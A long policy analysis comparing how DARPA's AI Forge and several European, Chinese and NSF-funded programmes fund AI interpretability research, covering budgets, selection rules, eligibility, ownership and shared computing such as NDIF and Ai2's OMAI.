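AI Forge is a US government programme that offers university teams a year's funding for research on AI for national security, including interpretability. DARPA and NSF run it with the federal centre for AI standards. They designed it to bring in the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies have computing power and expertise that universities lack. The programme's interpretability challenges call for tools to study existing models, and none calls for a transparent architecture. By August 2026 well over a hundred universities had signed up, but the programme's public list of participants included no companies.

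### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

AI Forge began with a sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The sentence, which DARPA quotes in the AI Forge research guide, calls for a technology development programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency that also helps fund the TRAILS institute. The sentence mentions no budget or deadline, and it let DARPA decide whether interpretability meant reading existing models or designing readable ones.

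In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to settle the agenda. Eight frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models) attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 agencies in the intelligence services and the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. DARPA reports that the attendees agreed on the main challenges. Its guide doesn't name the companies. Neither the guide nor DARPA's June announcement lists university researchers, who would do the work, among the attendees.

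DARPA published the resulting 15 challenges on 1 June 2026 and gave US universities three weeks to describe what they could offer. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), allowed each university one response of up to eight pages, approved by a senior official such as the vice president for research. DARPA also asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of being chosen, and asked those that hadn't to explain which terms usually delayed them.

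DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. Responding took little effort compared with writing a research proposal, and it put the university into a repository of potential partners. The number therefore shows that universities wanted to be eligible, but it is much weaker evidence that they liked the programme's design. DARPA presents it as proof of an urgent national demand for the programme, which is a strong conclusion to draw from responses that took so little effort.

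### What DARPA wants from interpretability

DARPA defines interpretability as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans, which is broad enough to include research that doesn't examine a model's internals. DARPA wants "operational" interpretability, which people can use on a mission to anticipate failures and decide when to step in. It also wants teams to test their methods on realistic benchmarks, which is welcome because XAI had dropped its shared tests.

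The first of the five challenges is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. DARPA wants methods that establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Suppose a model identifies a truck as hostile. A correlational method might link that answer to the markings on the truck's door. With a causal method, researchers would alter the model's internal representation of the markings and check whether the answer changed. They should also be able to predict what the model will do when mud covers the door, before anyone relies on it in those conditions.

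For the second challenge, teams have to explain failures that emerge only after many steps, without access to the model's internals. For example, an AI agent that manages fuel orders might record a quantity in gallons as litres on the second day and order far too little on the nineteenth. Investigators could replay the log with the early entry corrected and see whether the later mistake disappears. This is difficult because a long log contains thousands of possible causes and the agent's surroundings change along the way. DARPA wants tools that monitor such systems continuously and keep records that investigators can verify.

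DARPA's third challenge is to automate explanation, since specialists can't analyse every model by hand. The software would have to produce different explanations for different users and work with text, images, audio and other sensor data. DARPA warns that automated explanations could be fluent but false, a weakness shared by XAI's bird captions, so it requires the explanations to be checked continuously. The fourth challenge is to study a whole agent, including its goals, plans, tools and memory. One suggestion is to build behavioural "fingerprints" that link a type of failure to a particular component or training process.

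The fifth challenge, on judging AI systems that do scientific research beyond human expertise, has little to do with how a model works. Teams would develop ways to check proofs, experiments and explanations, and to test whether automated judges are reliable.

The other two research areas are AI control, which concerns keeping systems within their operators' intentions, and adversarial robustness, which concerns protecting them from attack. Some of that work would change the models themselves.

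DARPA wants a "broadly applicable" science of model behaviour, and a new transparent architecture would help explain only the models that use it. Agencies that plan to buy systems based on commercial models also have reason to prefer tools that work on those models. A team could still argue that a transparent architecture is the surest answer to the first challenge, because an operator could read the cause of a decision directly from the model. DARPA's own programme for new designs is CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning.

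### From an abstract to a subcontract

Two bodies handle the process. The Governing Council chooses the projects, and the nonprofit Riverside Research administers the call and the awards. Matthew Marge, DARPA's manager for the programme, described the structure at a conference in August. Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*, shows DARPA as the lead and NSF as co-lead. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that operates the programme's online platform, sets out the steps:

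1. A university joins the AI Forge Forum. It doesn't need an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.
2. Riverside posts the call for proposals, and each interested university emails it an abstract of up to five pages, with a signed endorsement from the administration and the CVs of key staff.
3. Riverside passes the abstracts to the Governing Council, which decides which teams to invite.
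4. The invited teams present their projects on Pitch Day, in person or online. They generally pay for their own travel.
5. The council picks the winners and gives Riverside their names. Riverside notifies all the teams and negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The winners work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

Riverside has no vote on the winners in this account, though it must approve any outside partners or consultants. Using Riverside saves time because DARPA can deal with one organisation, which then signs up the universities. The question about 30-day subcontracts was evidently meant to find out how quickly they could move. The process gives the council much more discretion than NSF's merit review does. GovSignals mentions a technical review of the abstracts but doesn't identify the reviewers.

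Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. The rules exclude national laboratories and other government research centres even as partners, but a company can take part if Riverside agrees. A start-up such as Guide Labs could contribute its experience with transparent models if a university led the work.

Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it sends more, the council will see only the first that meets the requirements. This saves the organisers a lot of reading, but it shifts part of the selection to university administrators. A university with three interpretability groups has to choose among them, and the chosen group must also beat colleagues who work on computer security. An unusual architecture could be rejected at that stage without anyone at DARPA or NSF hearing of it. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining another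 university's bid, which doesn't count against their own institution.

### What $1.5 million buys

In the first cycle a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and the university's overhead. As an example, assume an overhead rate of 55% on every other cost:

money for research = $1,500,000 ÷ 1.55 ≈ $968,000

The remaining $532,000 or so goes to the university. If a researcher costs $120,000 a year (also an assumption), the project can employ about eight people, with nothing left for travel. Universities exempt some costs, such as tuition, from overhead, so the team would have slightly more to spend. Under Schmidt Sciences' 10% limit on indirect costs, the same $1.5 million would leave the team about $1,364,000.

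This is a lot for one year. It is more than three times the yearly value of the largest awards in NSF's programme with Amazon, and comparable to an XAI team's yearly budget. But those programmes paid for three or four years, long enough for a student to start and finish a project.

DARPA had led universities to expect more. In June it described projects costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher", and Marge repeated the range in a letter to researchers, which others reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. On the assumptions above, $3 million would pay for about 16 researchers, and the first-cycle cap halved that. DARPA did not say in June whether the range covered computing, so part of the reduction may come from counting different costs. Later cycles could have a different cap.

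Computing does not count towards the cap. GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need and leave them out of the main budget. There is no fixed limit per project, but applicants must give a realistic figure and justify it. This support could be worth more than the cash to anyone who wants to train a new architecture, because training a design as inefficient as OpenAI's sparse models could quickly use up $968,000. Applicants still have to persuade the council that training a new model answers one of its challenges.

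Credits, like the API access that came with Schmidt Sciences' awards, are less useful to researchers who want to study the internals of a leading model. The first cycle offers access through the cloud and doesn't support running models on a university's own machines. This suits the second challenge, where teams can't use internals. For the first challenge, a team without a special arrangement would have to study a model with public weights, and its findings might not carry over to the closed models that agencies use.

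The ownership rules resemble those of the Amazon programme. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, or an equivalent if the government approves. They must also disclose any earlier intellectual property that the project relies on. In June, DARPA warned universities not to respond if they couldn't accept shared ownership terms. DARPA wants companies to take up the research, so it would probably regard it as a success if AI companies put the resulting tools into their products.

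### What have the companies contributed?

The eight companies at the January workshop contributed advice. There is little public evidence that any company has contributed more than that. In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 universities and 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command. The list had no section for companies.

Such a list may be out of date, and a company may have made a private agreement. Marge's slides from the same month show frontier companies on a Scientific Advisory Board and include model credits and computing in the plan for the forum. They also raise the possibility of using "$3T already spent" to solve hard problems. But they don't establish which companies have joined, how much computing they have promised or whether the government will pay for it, so until that is known, AI Forge is a public-private programme mainly in its design.

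DARPA tells companies that they can gain credibility with national security customers, help shape the systems that will verify future AI, and draw on university talent for pre-competitive research. It also told universities that it would share their responses with company representatives once the companies joined, so a company could learn who was working on what at nearly 130 institutions.

Critics of the Amazon programme feared that a sponsor would influence which questions researchers asked. At AI Forge, eight companies helped to write the questions before any of them had publicly committed money or computing. But agencies that might buy AI also took part, and they have good reasons to want problems exposed. Three of the first five interpretability challenges concern finding or tracing failures in deployed systems, so the list does not seem designed to flatter the companies that build them.

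### A second cycle before the first results

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. The second set, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15, grouped under four headings. Interpretability has gone from five challenges to two, which are to predict emerging failures and to establish their causes. CAISI appears there under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

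The cut is less severe than it looks. The challenge on judging scientific research has moved to a new heading, AI assurance, where it fits better, and the new pair seems to cover the causal and long-term failure challenges. Automated explanation and the interpretability of agents no longer have their own entries, though a team could probably work on either as a way to predict or trace failures. There is still no entry for transparent architectures, and the new wording favours monitoring and diagnosis even more clearly.

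GovSignals promised a schedule for the next round on 23 October. Its site showed no active projects or published results in August, and there seems to have been no public announcement of an award by early December 2026. No team is known to have started, so the revised challenges can't reflect what the first teams learned. DARPA says it revises the challenges often because AI research changes quickly. That is true, but it can revise a challenge before a 12-month project meant to answer it has ended.

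### Speed, citizenship and the military customer

A quick programme has advantages in this field. XAI took about two years to get from planning to its first funded work, and by the time it ended, interest had mostly shifted away from the models it set out to explain. With AI Forge, DARPA went from the Action Plan to the close of the first call in little more than a year. If results arrive within another year, they may still apply to models in use.

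The terms favour groups that already have tools they can adapt. A university can't easily recruit eight people for a 12-month job, so a winning team will consist mostly of existing students and staff. Building a transparent language model can also take a lot of preparation, such as the concept labelling that Guide Labs had to do before training. A university team could perhaps design a small model and compare it with an ordinary one within a year, but the published terms don't offer a second year to scale it up. The final demonstration adds to the pressure to choose something that will work on the day.

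A project's leader and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. In June DARPA expected to apply the same restriction to all key researchers, but the first-cycle rules are looser. GovSignals confirms that someone on an H-1B work visa may serve as technical lead, though only leaders and co-leaders may present on Pitch Day. All foreign participants, including permanent residents, must submit extra forms and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage.

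The need to protect results hardly justifies these rules, since teams are supposed to publish their software for anyone to use. The rules are easier to justify if teams get access to sensitive data or models during the project. Marge's slides mention operationally relevant data, and companies may be wary of who gets access to an unreleased model. A rule that applied only to projects with such access would exclude fewer people. Under the current rules, an untenured professor on a visa who has the best idea for a new architecture must find a colleague to lead the project and make the case for it.

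The military focus has its greatest effect on what counts as a good explanation. DARPA wants explanations for operators, auditors and officials who approve systems for use. Rudin's examples were prisoners and patients, who need to know why a model made a decision about them and how to challenge it. Some tools will serve both groups, and the open licences would let a hospital use them. But an operator trained on a system can work with a diagnostic display that would mean nothing to a prisoner, so a project could fully satisfy the Governing Council and still be of little use to a prisoner in court.

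The focus also affects how much the programme adds to what companies would do anyway. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems. That is plausible for strict military certification, but less so for failures in long-running agents, which every company that sells agents has a reason to fix. Public money may still help there, because AI Forge teams are expected to release their code, while a company can keep its solution private. The people who reposted Marge's letter on LessWrong, which many AI safety researchers read, supported the programme for a different reason. They saw it as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems, where a failure could kill people.

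## How have Europe and China organised their programmes?

The organisers of AI Forge asked companies for advice on the problems and left the research to universities. European programmes have involved companies more closely. In France's Confiance.ai, manufacturers supplied the problems and worked on them with public research institutes. The Dutch ROBUST programme places doctoral students in laboratories shared by universities and companies, and an industry and research association advises the European Union on its calls for proposals. In China, a state agency provides both the money and the topics for the country's explainable AI plan. Of these programmes, the Chinese plan was most clearly intended to replace opaque networks with a new kind of model, although its later calls have leaned towards scientific and industrial applications.

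### French companies bring their own problems

The French technological research institute IRT SystemX led Confiance.ai, which ran from 2021 to September 2024 with a budget of €45 million. The programme dealt with AI for critical systems, in which a wrong decision can injure someone or halt a factory. SystemX's *Confiance.ai* lists Airbus, Renault, Air Liquide, Naval Group and the engine maker Safran among the partners, along with the public research bodies CEA and Inria.

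The 13 core partners began with six use cases, each a task from a company's own business with its data and requirements. In a hypothetical example, a carmaker wants a camera to reject bad welds. Its engineers know how many bad welds the system is allowed to miss, and its inspectors want to know why it rejected a particular weld. Researchers might build one tool that tests the network under different lighting and another that highlights the part of the image that mattered most. If the tools don't depend on anything specific to welding, an aircraft maker can try them on photographs of engine parts.

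Shared use cases can also allow the comparisons that XAI lacked. If several research groups work on the same company's images, they can compare their methods, and the company can judge whether an improvement is worth having.

But use cases also direct research towards the models that companies already own. An engineer with a working weld detector wants to certify that detector rather than replace it with a concept bottleneck model. According to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*, the programme's methodology covered several qualities, including explainability, robustness and reliability.

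It is unclear how the state and the companies split the €45 million. The programme also advertised the equivalent of more than 300 full-time staff. Over four years, €45 million comes to €37,500 a year for each of 300 people, which is too little to employ a French engineer. Either the partners paid many of the staff from other budgets, or fewer than 300 people worked at any one time. If the partners did pay, they contributed more than the budget suggests.

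The programme grew to nearly fifty partners, partly through calls that brought in start-ups and laboratories. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods, a digital common good* presents the results as a methodology that any business can apply. SystemX and several large companies then founded the European Trustworthy AI Association, which offers the methodology and a set of open-source tools (IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*). The association's members have a reason to maintain these tools.

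SystemX has also started a 48-month project on trust in generative and hybrid AI, with about ten new use cases. Hybrid AI usually combines learned models with explicit knowledge, so this project could come closer to transparent architectures than Confiance.ai did. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* lists six industrial partners, including Naval Group and Safran. Their return is some evidence that they found the first programme useful. Airbus, Renault and Air Liquide are not among the six, though they may be involved through the association.

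Most public information about the results comes from IRT SystemX, which had a stake in them. SystemX says it played a critical role in developing European standards for evaluating and certifying AI components. That may well be true, but a list of certified products that rely on the tools would be stronger evidence.

### An association that advises the EU

The EU's AI, Data and Robotics Partnership is less closely tied to any one product. In June 2021 the European Commission signed an agreement with Adra, which represents companies and researchers in the three fields. Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021) announced €1.3 billion of public money through Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and €1.3 billion of private investment, both for 2021 to 2030.

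The public half of this €2.6 billion reaches researchers through Horizon Europe's calls for proposals, and the private half is investment that Adra's side undertakes to make, so the money does not sit in a single fund. Both amounts are upper limits, given as "up to" in Adra's poster for prospective members, *The AI, Data and Robotics partnership (2021-2030)* (2022). Because the money covers robots and data as well as AI, the total is a poor guide to spending on interpretability.

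The private half could include spending that companies had planned before the partnership existed, so it may not all be new funding. Researchers also can't draw on this money. Horizon Europe normally pays the full eligible costs of a research project, so a university doesn't need a company to match its grant.

European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership* (2021) sets out the relationship between the two sides. "Co-programmed" means that Adra helps to shape the programme while the Commission keeps control of the calls. An idea becomes a project in five steps:

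1. Adra draws up a research agenda and suggests topics.
2. The Commission writes the calls, consulting the EU's member governments. It doesn't have to accept Adra's suggestions.
3. Groups of universities, companies and institutes apply, usually from several countries.
4. Independent experts score the applications for scientific excellence, likely impact and the quality of the plan.
5. The Commission awards the grants, and the participants own the results they produce.

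A topic can change a lot between the first suggestion and the published call. Suppose Adra suggested a call on transparent language models. Its robotics members might ask to add energy efficiency, and governments might want demonstrations in industry. The published call could then list a readable design as one of four desired results, and a team could win funding with an efficient model that nobody can read. Something similar happened to interpretability in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

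Yochai Benkler's objection to Amazon's role at NSF applies here too, though less strongly. Adra represents many companies as well as researchers, so a single company would struggle to steer a call towards its own products. But Adra's industrial members all gain from calls that fund technology they can sell. People affected by opaque decisions, such as loan refusals, have no comparable association advising the Commission on AI research.

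The partnership also has a support project, Adra-e, which helps the association and the Commission. When the project's organisers applied in October 2021, they considered the partnership critical for Europe but highly ambitious, because the field was broad and fragmented. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers the project's work up to June 2025. It was written by people whose job is to help the partnership succeed, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

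### Dutch laboratories with a company sponsor

ROBUST pays for 170 doctoral students over ten years, about ten in each of 17 new laboratories. The laboratories belong to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch network that already had 30. The participants include 17 universities and other knowledge institutions, 19 industry sponsors and 15 civil-society organisations (Amsterdam Science Park, 2023).

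Companies, knowledge institutions and other partners have to raise most of the money. The University of Amsterdam's *Total project budget of over 87 million, including 17 new labs* (2023) gives a total of €87.3 million, of which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) contributes €25 million and the economics ministry €7.5 million. The remaining €54.8 million, or 63%, comes from the partners. For each euro from NWO, other sources therefore contribute about €2.50.

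It is unclear whether every laboratory has to meet the same ratio. *Four new AI labs start with a total of 16 million euros* lists NWO and companies as the funders of the four ROBUST laboratories in Nijmegen. If NWO divided its €25 million equally among the 17 laboratories, those four would receive about €5.9 million. Companies would then pay the other €10.1 million of the €16 million total, or roughly €1.70 for every euro from NWO.

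Matching on this scale shows that companies want the research, but it also gives them a veto, because a question that no sponsor will pay for doesn't get a laboratory, however good the scientific case. The budget also depends on the sponsors. University of Amsterdam's *UvA-led consortium wins NWO support for long-term programme on trustworthy AI* (2021) put the total at over €95 million. By 2023 the total had fallen by about €8 million while NWO's share stayed the same, so the loss must have come from the other contributions.

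NWO's funding was part of a national effort to invest in "explainable and trustworthy AI". Holland High Tech calls explanation methods an essential part of ROBUST, but names accuracy, reliability, repeatability, resilience and security as the principles it focuses on. A model can have all five and still be opaque. A student could design a transparent architecture in one of the laboratories, but would need a sponsor who saw a use for it.

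*Trustworthy AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (van Gerven, 2024) describes a Radboud University team's work on models, algorithms and demonstrators for the chip industry. Chip engineers already measure quantities such as temperature and pressure, and they know much of the physics that connects them. A model built on those quantities would start with meaningful variables, an advantage Rudin also had with court records. The programme also supports small companies through AI clinics, which TU Delft is adding alongside its three new laboratories.

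The ten-year term is ROBUST's most unusual feature. A Dutch doctorate usually takes about four years, long enough for a student to build a new design, find out why it fails and build another, whereas AI Forge allows 12 months. Doctoral students also have to publish a thesis, so at least some of the results will become public, even if the company's data stay private. It is less clear how the partners divide patents and software. ROBUST still has years to run, and most descriptions of its work so far come from its members.

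### China's plan to open the black box

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds basic research, and its plan covers "explainable and generalizable" AI methods. (The Chinese word for "explainable" can also mean "interpretable".) In its call *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022), the agency said it wanted to combine rules with learning to end deep learning's dependence on "black box" algorithms. The resulting methods were supposed to work across speech, images and video.

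NSFC sought new designs rather than better explanations of existing ones. One topic was combining machine learning with symbolic computation to overcome the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, which is similar to what DARPA now intends with CLARA. Another was an explainable system that would handle at least three types of data and reach the same accuracy with one ten-thousandth as many training examples. NSFC offered about RMB 3 million (roughly $420,000) for such a project, which suggests it didn't expect many teams to reach the target.

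NSFC awards three sizes of grant. Cultivation projects are small and exploratory. Key support projects go to teams that already have good results, and integration projects combine the most promising lines of work on a larger scale. The totals below are the planned number of awards multiplied by their size, and cover direct costs only.

| Call | Cultivation | Key support | Integration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
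| 2022 | 20–25 of RMB 800,000 | 6–8 of RMB 3 million | None | RMB 34–44 million |
| 2025 | 15 of RMB 400,000 | 6 of RMB 3 million | 3 of RMB 8–12 million | RMB 48–60 million |
| 2026 | None | 5 of RMB 2 million | 4 of RMB 3–5 million | RMB 22–30 million |

Even the 2025 call was worth at most about $8.3 million, spread over three to four years. DARPA budgeted more than twice that for XAI in 2019 alone. Lower salaries in China narrow the gap in how many researchers the money can fund, but not in how much computing it can buy.

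The sequence of grants helps architecture research because a team could test an idea with a cultivation grant in 2022, then apply for an integration project in 2025 once it had something to scale up. The UK's Alignment Project, by contrast, couldn't promise its winners a second round. But NSFC has since cut the largest grants by more than half, and in 2026 it offered no cultivation grants for new ideas.

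### Would the new designs be readable?

The most ambitious architecture topic, in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), called for a general-purpose language model that stores its knowledge separately from the part that reasons. The funded team had to train a model of at least 7 billion weights from scratch on at least a trillion tokens. The minimum size is about that of Guide Labs' transparent model.

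The grant could pay for this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token:

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² calculations

A modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 29,000 hours to complete the run. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost just under $60,000. The smallest integration grant that year was worth about $1.1 million, so the team could afford slower chips and several failed attempts.

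Separating memory from reasoning might make a model easier to understand. If the memory held readable statements, a person could look up the fact behind an answer, correct it and see the answer change. However, NSFC asked for memory that was "highly compressible" and "distributed", and information stored that way is usually hard for people to read. NSFC required teams to show that the architecture was effective, but set no separate test of whether people could follow it.

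The same is true of the 2026 call, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026). One integration project is to study how networks learn, including why training sometimes becomes unstable, and use the resulting theory to design a new architecture. The team must train it on at least 30 billion tokens and show that it outperforms the standard design for language models. A key support project is to build geometric symmetry into at least three existing types of network module, so that turning an image, for example, has a predictable effect on the output. This would give engineers a guarantee about the model's behaviour, but its other calculations could be as obscure as before.

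Explainability has also become less prominent in the individual topics. In 2022, three of the 12 topic descriptions mentioned it as a goal or feature of the work. In 2025, four of 17 did, including those on models for diagnosing rare diseases and analysing chemical reactions. In 2026, only one of 11 did, on scientific imaging. These counts are a crude measure, since research on how networks learn can help people understand the networks without mentioning explainability. Still, the plan's title gives a poor idea of what a typical project now does. NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023) already gave prominence to applications in medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics.

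Some work on readable designs may fall under other headings. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists 17 NSFC research plans, including one on intelligent software that covers the theory and verification of systems combining neural networks with logic. The software plan's 2026 awards total about RMB 49 million, compared with RMB 22–30 million for explainable AI.

### Do companies take part in China?

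The calls for 2022, 2025 and 2026 don't require companies to contribute money. By 2025, however, NSFC expected key support projects to be grounded in links between industry, universities, research institutes and users, a condition missing from the 2022 call. Companies can therefore matter to an application without being funders. The calls don't show how many companies have joined the winning projects.

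Some of NSFC's 2026 grants are too small to cover their targets, so the winners will need hospitals, manufacturers or other public programmes to pay for much of the work. For RMB 3–5 million, at most about $700,000, one team is supposed to collect pathology data on 500,000 patients from at least 100 centres, train a model with 30 billion weights and test the results in 100 medical institutions. Another has to produce at least three prototype aerospace engines. NSFC may get a lot for its money, but it will be hard to tell which results depended on its grants.

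NSFC sets the topics, and applicants choose their own objectives and methods within them. Applicants need a senior professional title, which rules out most young researchers, and the calls exclude postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. As under AI Forge's citizenship rules, an ineligible researcher with a new idea may need an eligible colleague to lead the project.

Project leaders must follow NSFC's data-sharing rules and attend a yearly meeting with the other teams. Some topics also call for open databases, such as one of at least 100,000 designs for a type of fusion reactor. The calls do not specify who owns a new architecture or whether the team must release its weights. They also omit results from earlier rounds, and there seems to be no public evaluation of the plan, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of the projects has made AI more transparent.

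The table compares the four programmes on the five design choices.

| Choice | Confiance.ai | EU partnership | ROBUST | China's research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | French state; partners' share unclear | EU and private investors, up to €1.3 billion each | NWO, a ministry and partners | NSFC; no company share required |
| Who sets the agenda | Industrial partners, through use cases | Commission, advised by Adra | Universities and sponsors, within a national theme | NSFC |
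| Who selects | Programme partners | Commission, using independent experts | NWO chose the consortium | NSFC |
| Who owns the results | Open-source tools; other terms unclear | Participants that produce them | Unclear | Data-sharing rules; ownership not covered in the calls |
| What access comes with the money | Company problems and expertise | Depends on the project's partners | Shared laboratories | None listed |

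## What do funders gain by paying for shared models and computing?

AI Forge and the Alignment Project offer computing to the projects they fund. NSF has also paid for models and computing that researchers can use without winning a project grant. It awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers examine the internals of large open models over the internet. NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia also backed a $152 million project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, to build models and publish what went into them. Both awards make it cheaper to study the usual kinds of model but do less for transparent architectures.

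### Why a commercial model is hard to study

Customers of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can send text and read the reply. Interpretability researchers also need the model's weights and its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of commercial services cannot observe or alter these internal steps.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example using Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Setting three activations in one layer to 10 can make the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". A customer could get the same word by changing the prompt, but wouldn't learn which part of the network was responsible.

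Another common experiment, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", that activation probably carries information about the city.

Public weights make these experiments possible, but a large model doesn't fit on one processor. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the sum is:

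100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

A high-end Nvidia A100 or H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights alone would fill two and a half of these processors, so a researcher needs at least three. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the memory needed but make the model slightly less exact. The largest open models are several times bigger, and researchers running one themselves must also split it across many processors.

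Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found signs of this problem in a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Researchers kept using weak models even after much better open ones came out. The NDIF team suspects that engineering and computing costs are part of the reason. That is plausible, but small models are also good enough for some questions, such as how a network closes a quotation mark.

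### Running an experiment on NDIF

David Bau's team at Northeastern built NDIF so that researchers wouldn't have to run the model themselves. An experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher writes it on an ordinary computer with NNsight, a free programming library.
2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a description of which values to read or change and at what point in the model's calculation, and sends it to NDIF.
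3. NDIF runs the model with those operations inserted. Several people can share one copy of the model because each person's changes apply only to that person's run.
4. NDIF returns the values that the researcher asked to save.

Researchers usually don't have to wait for the model to load, because it is already in memory. In the team's tests, experiments on models with 3 billion or more weights ran faster through NDIF than on a cluster the researcher had to set up. With smaller models, the time spent communicating with NDIF outweighed the gain.

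NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six machines with four older A40s each. The H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The H200 machine can therefore hold either model but not both. NDIF labels these two models "warm" and two smaller Llama models "hot", which presumably means users have to wait for the larger ones to load.

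There seems to be no public count of NDIF's users. The service reports more than 1,200 members in its online chat group and more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight. A separate NDIF list has 32 papers. None of these figures is a good substitute for a user count, because anyone can join the chat group and researchers can run NNsight on their own hardware.

*NDIF*, a conference poster from the team, mentions published research on how models represent the same concept in different languages, how they process sentences, and whether they can reason about people's beliefs. These are studies of trained networks, the kind of research NDIF was built for.

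NDIF does not give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer a similar service without handing over their weights, since researchers would send their experiments to the model and get back only the results. Companies might still refuse, for instance because detailed activations could help a rival copy a model.

### A small European copy

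NSF's computing is open to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European version piloted in May and June 2025 at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The pilot received 29 applications and accepted 16 researchers from seven countries, chosen partly by whether its hardware could handle their experiments. Requests rose from a handful at first to more than 700 on one day in late June.

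The pilot divided eight processors, with 48 gigabytes of memory each, among three models. The largest model, with about 70 billion weights, took five processors. The smallest was GPT-2, whose 124 million weights need about a quarter of a gigabyte, but it took up a whole processor because the software couldn't share one between models. Sharing a model among many users saves a lot of money only if they want the same model. A service that hosts many rarely used models can waste much of its memory.

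### What Nvidia and NSF bought from Ai2

The Ai2 award, announced in August 2025, funds Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Multimodal models handle images or other data as well as text. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million.

NSF's and Nvidia's contributions are hard to compare. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes Nvidia's share as technology, resources and expertise, so a large part of it is probably in kind. If Nvidia valued its processors at the price customers pay, its contribution cost the company less than $77 million, because that price includes its profit. Ai2 still receives equipment it would otherwise have had to buy.

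Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* reports that Ai2 has five years to build the models and will release them with their complete weights and training data. In *Open by design* (2026), Ai2 also promises to share its tools and methods, and cites internal research which found that exploratory work accounts for 82% of the effort of training a model in "some cases". If Ai2 publishes its exploratory experiments, other groups can avoid repeating them, but this saves money only for groups that would have run them.

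The project's new computing cluster came online in May 2026, nearly nine months after the award. It uses Nvidia's B300 systems, and Cirrascale helps manage it. By then Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page already listed eight releases, so Ai2 must have trained those models on other machines. One of them dates from July 2025, a month before the announcement. The list is therefore better evidence of what Ai2 was working on than of what the award made possible.

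Ai2 published four more sets of models between 30 November and 3 December 2026. Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開* (2026) and ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* confirm that two of them came with weights, training data and code. Ai2 doesn't mention OMAI in its announcement of the series. The table shows these four and three of the earlier releases.

| Release | Date | Weights | Purpose | Listed under OMAI |
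|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | General language model | Yes |
| Molmo 2 | December 2025 | 8 billion in one version | Understanding images and video | Yes |
| Olmo Hybrid | March 2026 | 7 billion | More efficient language model | Yes |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Studying how models learn | Not stated |
| DR Tulu 2 | December 2026 | 4 billion | Searching for and combining information | Not stated |
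| MolmoWeb 2 | December 2026 | 4, 9 and 27 billion | Operating a web browser | Not stated |
| Molmo 3 | December 2026 | 4 and 8 billion | Judging positions and distances in 3D | Not stated |

Ai2 has so far kept its promise of openness and released models quickly. It has also changed the architecture of some models, but for reasons other than readability. Olmo Hybrid, for example, combines two ways of processing text so that it can learn from less data, in some cases about half as much.

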